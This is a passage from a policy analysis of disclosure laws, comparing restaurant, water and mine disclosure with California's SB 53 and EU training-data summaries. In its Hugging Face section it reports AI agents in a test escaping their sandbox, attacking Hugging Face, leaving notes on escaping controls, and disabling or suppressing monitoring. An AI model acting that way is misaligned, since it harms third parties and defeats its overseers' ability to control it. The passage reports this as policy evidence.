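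Investors also seem to value disclosure about a company's finances. *Mandated Disclosure, Stock Returns, and the 1964 Securities Acts Amendments* (Greenstone, Oyer and Vissing-Jorgensen, 2006) examines a law that extended reporting duties to large companies whose shares traded outside the main exchanges. Between when the law was proposed and when it took effect, shares of the companies it affected most outperformed comparable listed shares by 11.5–22.1%. The study measured share prices, so it is only indirect evidence about how disclosure affects companies' conduct. Some of the gain may have come at the expense of company insiders, who could no longer profit as easily from private information.

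When disclosed figures go unchecked, they can show improvements that independent measurements don't confirm. Since the late 1980s, the Toxics Release Inventory has required many American factories to report how much of each listed chemical they release. Reported releases fell by more than 40% over the next decade, and supporters of disclosure often cite this as a success. But the requirement began at the same time across the country, so it is hard to find a comparison group that would show whether it caused the fall. Factories may also estimate their releases instead of measuring them. In *Assessing the Accuracy of Self-Reported Data*, De Marchi and Hamilton (2006) compared the reports with readings from government air monitors and found that some large reported reductions did not appear in the readings.

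### Two accounts of when disclosure works

The law professors Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider called mandated disclosure a "spectacular failure" in 2011 and expanded the argument in a book, *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that most people do not read the required disclosures, do not understand them when they try, and do not make better choices as a result, and that each new mandate gives people more to read. Even they at first treated the Los Angeles restaurant grades as a model of simplicity, though by 2014 they doubted the reported fall in illness.

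Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil are more hopeful in *Full Disclosure* (2007). Many of the 18 disclosure policies they examined also failed, according to Shen and colleagues' summary, because the information was poor or companies found loopholes. But they argue that disclosure can succeed if people get information they can use when making a decision and the company notices and responds to their reaction. Restaurant grades were their leading example, so the re-analysis by Ho and colleagues weakens their case more than the sceptics'.

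Other research on consumers doesn't clearly support either side. Ho and colleagues cite a study in which ratings led patients to choose only slightly better nursing homes. In another, school grades affected house prices at first, but the effect faded because the grades varied so much by chance.

The mine and water results do not fit the sceptics' argument well. The mine reports were for investors, who are paid to read such documents, and the water reports may have worked through their effect on the suppliers themselves. Frontier model documentation also has mostly expert readers, so the complaint that ordinary people will not read it matters less than it would for a mortgage form. Shen and colleagues warn of a different danger, "transparency-washing", in which large technology companies use disclosure to give the illusion of real change.

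### The conditions for success, applied to frontier models

The studies suggest that a disclosure law is most likely to improve companies' conduct if the measure is simple, the people who read it can act on it, their response affects the company, and someone checks the figures. The table compares the cases with the documents SB 53 requires from large developers.

| Case | What the public sees | Who can react | Who produces the figures |
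|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurants | A letter grade | Diners | County inspectors |
| Heart surgery | Adjusted death rates | Patients, insurers and employers | State agencies, from hospital records |
| Drinking water | Contaminants and violations | Residents and voters | The supplier |
| Mines | Safety citations and related records | Investors | Mostly federal inspectors |
| Frontier models | Summaries of risk assessments | Business customers, investors and legislators | The developer |

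A water violation is easy to understand because the law sets a limit for the contaminant. SB 53 sets no comparable limit for AI models. If legislators required a single safety grade, a developer could raise its grade without changing the model by choosing tests the model was likely to pass, much as the heart surgeons chose patients who were likely to live. A grade would be useful only if the developer did not choose the tests.

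Disclosure needs readers who can act on it, as diners can by choosing another restaurant and investors can by selling their shares. Frontier documentation partly meets this condition, since business customers and legislators can act on it. Readers also need to see the information at the right moment. The Yelp warnings appeared where people chose a restaurant, and the mine records became more effective when they moved into reports that investors already used. A transparency report on a developer's website is closer to the mine records before the move. Putting its main findings into purchasing documents or financial reports might help more than making the report longer.

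Restaurants graded A and B in Los Angeles differed by 5% in sales. If a worrying transparency report reduced a developer's sales by the same share, a company with $500 million in annual revenue would lose $25 million a year. SB 53's maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, so if customers reacted like diners, they could discipline developers much more strongly than the attorney general can.

Customers may not avoid a model with a dangerous ability the way they would avoid a restaurant with a dirty kitchen. A model that can find flaws in a bank's software may also be very good at ordinary programming, so a report of that ability could attract customers who read it as a sign of quality. Reports of weak safeguards are more like reports of bad hygiene, especially for customers who would suffer from the failure themselves.

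The frontier documents are weakest on independent checking. As with the Toxics Release Inventory, the organisation that benefits from good figures also supplies them, but there is no equivalent of the government's air monitors to check them against. Shen and colleagues point out that some claims, such as that people agreed to the use of their data, cannot be verified by examining the finished model. A correction may then have to come from a worker or supplier who knows what happened.

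The Economics Observatory also expects standards for companies' social responsibility reports to have more effect if somebody enforces them. Tobacco and alcohol companies, it notes, report more than most as a way to shape their reputations, so extensive reporting is poor evidence of good conduct.

Restaurant inspectors in New York differed so much from one another that the city's grades were unreliable. In *Fudging the nudge*, Daniel Ho, who led the restaurant re-analysis, recommends publishing detailed inspection data so that outsiders can check how well a grading system works. For AI, the equivalent would be publishing results for each test question and attempt, with dangerous details removed.

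Drinking water is a partial exception to this if suppliers improved because writing the reports made them examine their own work. A frontier developer might benefit in the same way. The gain would probably be small at companies that already study their models closely, and larger at a company that first compared its safeguards with its test results when it had to publish a summary.

### Rare disasters and other people's losses

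The earlier studies could measure harm because it happened often. American water suppliers broke the main rule on bacteria about 9,900 times a year between 1997 and 2003. Los Angeles averaged 213 hospital admissions a year for salmonella, and researchers still disagree about whether its restaurant grades worked.

Researchers judging a disclosure law for AI would have almost no catastrophes to count. Suppose the chance of an AI catastrophe is 1% a year, and a law cuts it to 0.5%. The chance of getting through ten years without one would be about 90% without the law and 95% with it. A decade without a catastrophe would therefore be very weak evidence about whether the law had worked, even though it had halved the risk. Researchers will have to measure something more common, such as minor incidents, delayed releases or added safeguards. Like restaurant inspection scores, these are indirect measures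 of risk, and developers can improve them without reducing the chance of a catastrophe.

Disclosure has worked best where companies could respond to repeated small failures. A restaurant with a poor grade can clean its kitchen before the next inspection, and a water supplier that reports a violation this year can prevent one next year. A severe harm leaves less room for correction, so a report on catastrophic risk has to prompt a response to a warning sign before any harm occurs, when people can still reasonably disagree about whether the danger is real.

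Finally, most victims of a catastrophe would be neither customers nor investors. The mine study is somewhat encouraging, because miners benefited from a document written for shareholders. Accidents cost mine owners money, so investors had a financial reason to care about them. That reason weakens as the possible harm grows. If a company worth $10 billion causes $100 billion of damage, its shareholders can lose only their $10 billion and have no financial reason to worry about the rest. Graham describes disclosure as a tool of government that is now used alongside safety standards and taxes. In the water and mining industries, disclosure supplemented binding standards, and people could learn from the reports when a company had broken one. Under SB 53, by contrast, developers report mainly against limits they have written themselves.

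## What the first frontier AI disclosure laws have changed

In SB 53's first year, California's attorney general had two obvious occasions to use the law against OpenAI. In February a watchdog accused the company of breaking its own safety framework, and in July OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face. The attorney general sued OpenAI in November, but the heading of his complaint cites two laws, both older than SB 53.

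### What developers publish now

SB 53 probably had the least effect on the companies that already published the most, such as OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI released a system card with GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model, in early February 2026, about five weeks after the law took effect. It had also published system cards promptly before the law.

A change is more likely at xAI, which earned no points for risks or safeguards in the 2025 transparency index. It dated its frontier AI framework 30 December 2025, two days before SB 53 took effect. The law very likely determined that timing, but the date doesn't show whether xAI now tests its models more thoroughly.

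Google published its model card for Gemini 2.5 late, which SB 53 would now forbid for a new frontier model. To find out whether Google, Meta and xAI have become quicker or more thorough, researchers would need to score the companies' 2026 documents on the same questions they used in 2025.

SB 53 did not require companies to make public some of the most informative disclosures of 2026. In October OpenAI reported that agents inside the company could suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring altogether, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). A month later OpenAI published research showing that models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. SB 53 would have required at most a confidential report on the first finding. By then OpenAI was under heavy pressure over the Hugging Face hack,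 which is a more likely reason for its openness than the law.

### Training-data summaries in California and Europe

AB 2013 led developers to publish documents about their training data, the subject they had been least willing to discuss. But OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI all kept their statements general, so copyright owners can learn very little from them.

The EU requires more, including public summaries under the AI Act. The AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin looked for these summaries and published its results in *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), five days after the Commission gained the power to fine providers. The lab found 39 summaries and graded 38. Most got a C for transparency and between a C- and a D for usefulness. The lab thinks another 20 models should have had a summary and did not, which would put compliance at 39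 out of 59, or about two thirds.

The gaps made the summaries less useful to the people they were meant to help. Most providers said they had used Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, but not which edition. The archive's operators update it regularly, so a newspaper that published an investigation in March 2025 cannot tell whether a provider's copy included that investigation. The official template includes a question about which web domains a provider crawled, but no provider named specific sites. Some, including Mistral, also left out the names of their crawlers, the programs that collect pages, so site owners do not know which ones to block.

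Other summaries were hard to find or interpret. OpenAI put its summary on a general help page, away from its model documentation. Google covered a broad family of models in one document, although the separate summaries that Anthropic and Mistral wrote for related models often showed important differences. Microsoft wrote that it "may use" a method to filter illegal content, which leaves it unclear whether it did. The researchers found only one summary from a Chinese provider, MiniMax, although DeepSeek, Alibaba and several others had recently released models.

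AIAL concludes that most providers are trying to "box-tick" their way out of their obligations. The missing sites and crawler names support this, because the template calls for both. The count of missing summaries is less certain, and AIAL calls its analysis preliminary. For example, OpenAI published a summary for GPT-5.6 Luna but not for GPT-5.6 Sol. If Sol is a variant of Luna without significant differences, one summary might lawfully cover both. If half of the 20 missing summaries had a similar explanation, compliance would be 39 out of 49, or 80%.

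Many of the summaries appeared only as the enforcement date approached, and developers had kept quiet about their data for years before that. The law therefore almost certainly caused developers to publish most of them, but so far it has done much less to make them useful.

### The first complaint under SB 53

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, relied only on public documents when it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53. It compared the company's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, with the system card for GPT-5.3-Codex. Chief executive Sam Altman had said the model was the first to reach the framework's "high" category for cybersecurity, meaning it might enable significant cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) describes the dispute in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*.

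OpenAI's framework requires models with high cyber risk to have safeguards against misalignment, such as a model deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding its abilities. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have released GPT-5.3-Codex without these safeguards. That would be illegal under SB 53, whereas before 2026 it would only have broken a promise.

OpenAI replied that the watchdog had misread the framework. The company said a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines high cyber risk with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in tests, and that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group agreed. The company admitted that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intention in the system card.

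The legal question depends on whether the framework requires safeguards for any model with high cyber risk, or only if the model is also autonomous. On the first reading, OpenAI needed the safeguards and seems to have broken its framework. On the second, it complied if its tests were right. But OpenAI concedes that it has no definitive way to measure long-range autonomy and relies on substitute tests. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already led the world on benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

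Nathan Calvin of Encode, an advocacy group, read the same documents and wrote that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The watchdog also argued that OpenAI should have corrected any unclear wording before the release. SB 53 does not specify whether a sentence in a system card can retroactively settle what the framework meant. If it can, a company could avoid an inconvenient commitment by reinterpreting it on the day it was due to apply.

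OpenAI's good faith might not be a complete defence. SB 53's exception for reasonable mistakes applies to what a company says, and does not clearly cover a failure to follow the framework. A court would have to decide, and there is no public sign that the case is close to reaching one. In February the attorney general's office told Nolan it was committed to enforcing state law, but would not confirm or deny that it was investigating. The office's November suit centres on a different event.

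The Midas Project's founder, Tyler Johnston, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing given how low the floor SB 53 sets is". The law still gave outsiders something definite to check, as its supporters had promised, but the public did not get a ruling on the allegation. Americans for Responsible Innovation noted that Governor Newsom himself had said the bill "does a little, not enough".

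### What came to light about Hugging Face

In July OpenAI was testing how well two of its most advanced models, GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased one, could carry out cyberattacks. It ran them without the filters that stop its public models from attempting dangerous hacking. The agents exploited a software flaw to escape their sealed environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face for about two and a half days. About 700 agents allegedly took part, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*.

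Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself and reported it to the FBI before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were responsible, according to a letter to OpenAI from the Iowa Attorney General (2026) and 14 other state attorneys general. OpenAI announced the incident on 21 July. The table shows how some of the main facts came out and which SB 53 duty comes closest to covering each.

| Fact | How the public learned of it | Nearest duty in SB 53 |
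|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face | OpenAI's announcement, after Hugging Face had detected the attack | Incident report, confidential |
| The agents took more than 17,000 hostile actions | Hugging Face's technical report | None |
| An agent had left notes on how to escape OpenAI's controls | Press reports | Quarterly summary of internal risks, confidential |
| Monitoring had been disconnected in some earlier tests | Press reports | Quarterly summary of internal risks, confidential |
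| OpenAI had lost control of agents more than 80 times in testing | The attorney general's complaint | Incident reports, if the events met the definition |

SB 53 did not require any of this to be public. The law requires transparency reports only when models are released, and one of the two models was unreleased. A company could also leave a danger it judged less than catastrophic out of even its confidential summaries.

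OpenAI may not have had to report the attack to the state. The duty to report a loss of control applies only if someone is killed or injured, and neither the letter nor the opening of California's complaint contains a claim that anyone was hurt. A separate rule on models that deceive their developer might apply, but it exempts tests designed to provoke deception. OpenAI could argue that the exemption covered a test designed to provoke hacking, and a critic could answer that hacking a target is different from deceiving the developer.

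If the duty did apply, OpenAI had 15 days from discovering the incident, so its report was due by 5 August at the latest. Had New York's 72-hour rule been in force, it would have moved that deadline to 24 July. No deadline of this kind would have helped during the attack, because the reporting period starts only when the developer discovers the incident. California keeps incident reports confidential, so the public cannot tell whether OpenAI filed one.

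The 15 attorneys general who wrote to OpenAI on 3 August had to rely on news stories and company statements. None represents a state with a frontier disclosure law. They suggested that OpenAI might have broken consumer-protection and data-privacy laws, and asked it to preserve 11 categories of material, including records of earlier intrusions and staff complaints about safeguards. The list is a fair indication of what investigators want but cannot find in a transparency report.

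In August, OpenAI said that SB 53, which it had once opposed, should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to Chen (2026) in *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. The Carnegie report by Ziosi and others lists how to sort incident information among the choices California must still make. That choice matters because the attack, one of the year's most serious failures, may not count as an incident under the present definition.

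### California's suit against OpenAI

California Attorney General Rob Bonta filed suit in San Francisco on 16 November. The heading of his *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and its public nuisance statute. Neither the heading nor the opening paragraphs cite SB 53, whose disclosure duties and penalties are in separate sections listed by the law firm O'Melveny. IBTimes UK describes two claims, one under each of the older laws.

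SB 53 could still help the state. The Unfair Competition Law prohibits unlawful business practices as well as unfair and fraudulent ones, so the state can prove its case by showing a breach of another statute. But the suit does not depend on SB 53 the way a suit over the Midas Project's complaint would.

The first claim is that OpenAI misled the public. The company had said it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but the state alleges that it ignored or missed signs that agents had already escaped. The second claim is that the testing was a public nuisance, meaning that it endangered the wider community. Bonta points to targets besides Hugging Face, including software databases and Australian government websites. He also alleges that agents gained administrator-level access to OpenAI's own critical systems.

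The older laws fit these allegations better than SB 53 does. SB 53's ban on false statements covers catastrophic risk and compliance with the published framework, so a misleading assurance about ordinary test security may fall outside it. The state accuses OpenAI of breaking its "own internal policies", but SB 53 enforces only the framework a company has published. The state also wants the court to order changes in how OpenAI works and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct, whereas SB 53 provides for civil penalties.

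The older law's penalties are smaller per violation, but the total depends on how the court counts violations. California is asking for $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 losses of control as 80 violations by each of the two named OpenAI entities, the total would be $400,000, less than half the maximum for a single violation of SB 53. If it counted every customer who had relied on a misleading statement, the total could be far higher.

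OpenAI denies obstructing the investigation. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said that every major AI laboratory had identified the same problem and that the suit appeared to single out OpenAI. He pointed to the technical and independent reports the company had published since July. OpenAI also says it has briefed the attorney general's office several times and has found no other incident as severe (Detrow and Myrow, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents hacking a software platform*). No court has ruled on the allegations.

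The suit offers opponents of disclosure laws some encouragement, but Bonta also complains that he cannot find out what happened. He says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. The number 80 came from OpenAI's admission to his office. If he is right, the state still lacks a full account, despite a year of mandatory documents and older laws that let it demand records.

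### Do binding promises become weaker?

The suit gives companies' lawyers a reason to cut reassuring sentences from public documents, and SB 53's penalties may lead them to weaken the promises as well. Critics of the law can point to Anthropic, which replaced its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, on 24 February 2026, less than two months after SB 53 took effect.

Anthropic had pledged in its old policy to pause development if safeguards were inadequate. Under the new one, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). The company weakened this commitment but expanded its disclosures, adding regular risk reports and a published plan for improving safety.

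The Future of Life Institute's Summer 2026 index found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta, like Anthropic, had weakened their safety commitments. OpenAI's reading of its framework in the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute arguably counts as another example, because it narrowed the cases in which the company had to act.

All this fits the claim that legal force weakens promises, but it fits other explanations too.

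| Possible cause | What researchers should find if it is the main one |
|---|---|
| Legal penalties | Commitments weaken mainly in frameworks that SB 53 covers, and much less at developers below the revenue threshold |
| Competition | Commitments weaken when a rival catches up, whether or not the law applies |
| Models reaching the limits | Companies rewrite the passage that would restrict their next model and leave the rest alone |
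| Better knowledge of the risks | Companies replace outdated passages with equally strict ones |

The size of the penalties makes the first explanation doubtful for a pledge to pause. If a pause cost a company $1 million a day in lost sales, one day would cost as much as the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53, and a serious pause might last months. The company would have a strong reason to drop the pledge even if no law enforced it. Anthropic's new exception, which concerns its lead over competitors, also points to competition.

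Penalties could matter more for promises that cost little to keep, such as running a particular test before release, because the fine might exceed the cost of keeping them. Even then, a lawyer could advise writing "we aim to" instead of "we will" to avoid an argument over a missed date. The institute's index compares companies as a whole, so it cannot show whether this has happened. All four companies it criticised are also large enough to have SB 53's full duties, so none of them can serve as an unregulated comparison.

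### How to isolate the laws' effect

Researchers could start by collecting every version of every framework since 2023, removing names and dates, and asking several readers to score each commitment on whether it states a measurable trigger, a definite response and any exceptions. If commitments became vaguer after SB 53 passed in September 2025, that would support the critics only if comparable commitments the law does not cover had not also become vaguer. A company's promises about child safety or election misuse could serve as the comparison, because SB 53 does not enforce them.

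Researchers can learn little from the states' different starting dates, because the same few developers will have to obey all three laws and one framework can serve every state, so no large developer will remain unaffected. The revenue threshold is more useful because, when a company crosses it, researchers could compare its documents from before and after with those of companies still below it. Perhaps only one or two developers will cross it in a given year, so this would produce case studies rather than reliable averages.

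Europe's staggered enforcement dates allow a better comparison. Providers have had to publish summaries for new models since August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until a year later, and enforcement for some older models starts only in 2027. If the threat of fines improves the summaries, those for newer models should have improved around August 2026, and those for older models from the same companies should improve later. Comparing models within a company would rule out anything that affected all its documents equally. AIAL has already built a grading method for this, though graders should not know when a company published each summary.

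Incident reports need a different method, because nobody knows how many incidents there are. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking and releasing one catch, then checking what share of a second catch is marked. California could do something similar. Suppose developers file 30 incident reports in a year, while victims, journalists and courts independently uncover 20 incidents that meet the legal definition, and six incidents are on both lists. Developers reported six of the 20 incidents that outsiders found, or 30%. If they reported the same share of all incidents, there were about 100 in all.

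The estimate would probably overstate how much companies report, because spectacular incidents are more likely both to be covered by newspapers and to be reported to the state, which inflates the overlap between the two. Analysts should also leave out reports that a company filed only after somebody else had exposed the incident. Only officials could do this work at present, because the public will see only anonymised totals.

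California could also run a randomised experiment. Each quarter, officials could choose some published documents at random and compare them with the unredacted versions and the underlying test records. If they told developers in advance which randomly chosen topics they might check, they could see whether developers wrote more accurately about a topic when they expected scrutiny. With so few developers, the experiment would take years, but randomising topics instead of companies would yield more comparisons. The state would first need the power to demand the test records.

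The suit against OpenAI may provide the most detailed evidence about a single company. Daniel Ho, the Stanford law professor who re-examined the restaurant grades, told Detrow and Myrow that discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant records, could produce a fuller account of what happened. Investigators could then compare what OpenAI's staff knew before July with what the company had published and what it had filed confidentially with the state. If the staff had recorded warnings that the filings left out, either the law's definitions were flawed or the company was dishonest. If the filings contained the warnings, whoever received the filings would be partly at fault. A settlement before trial could keep most of those records private.
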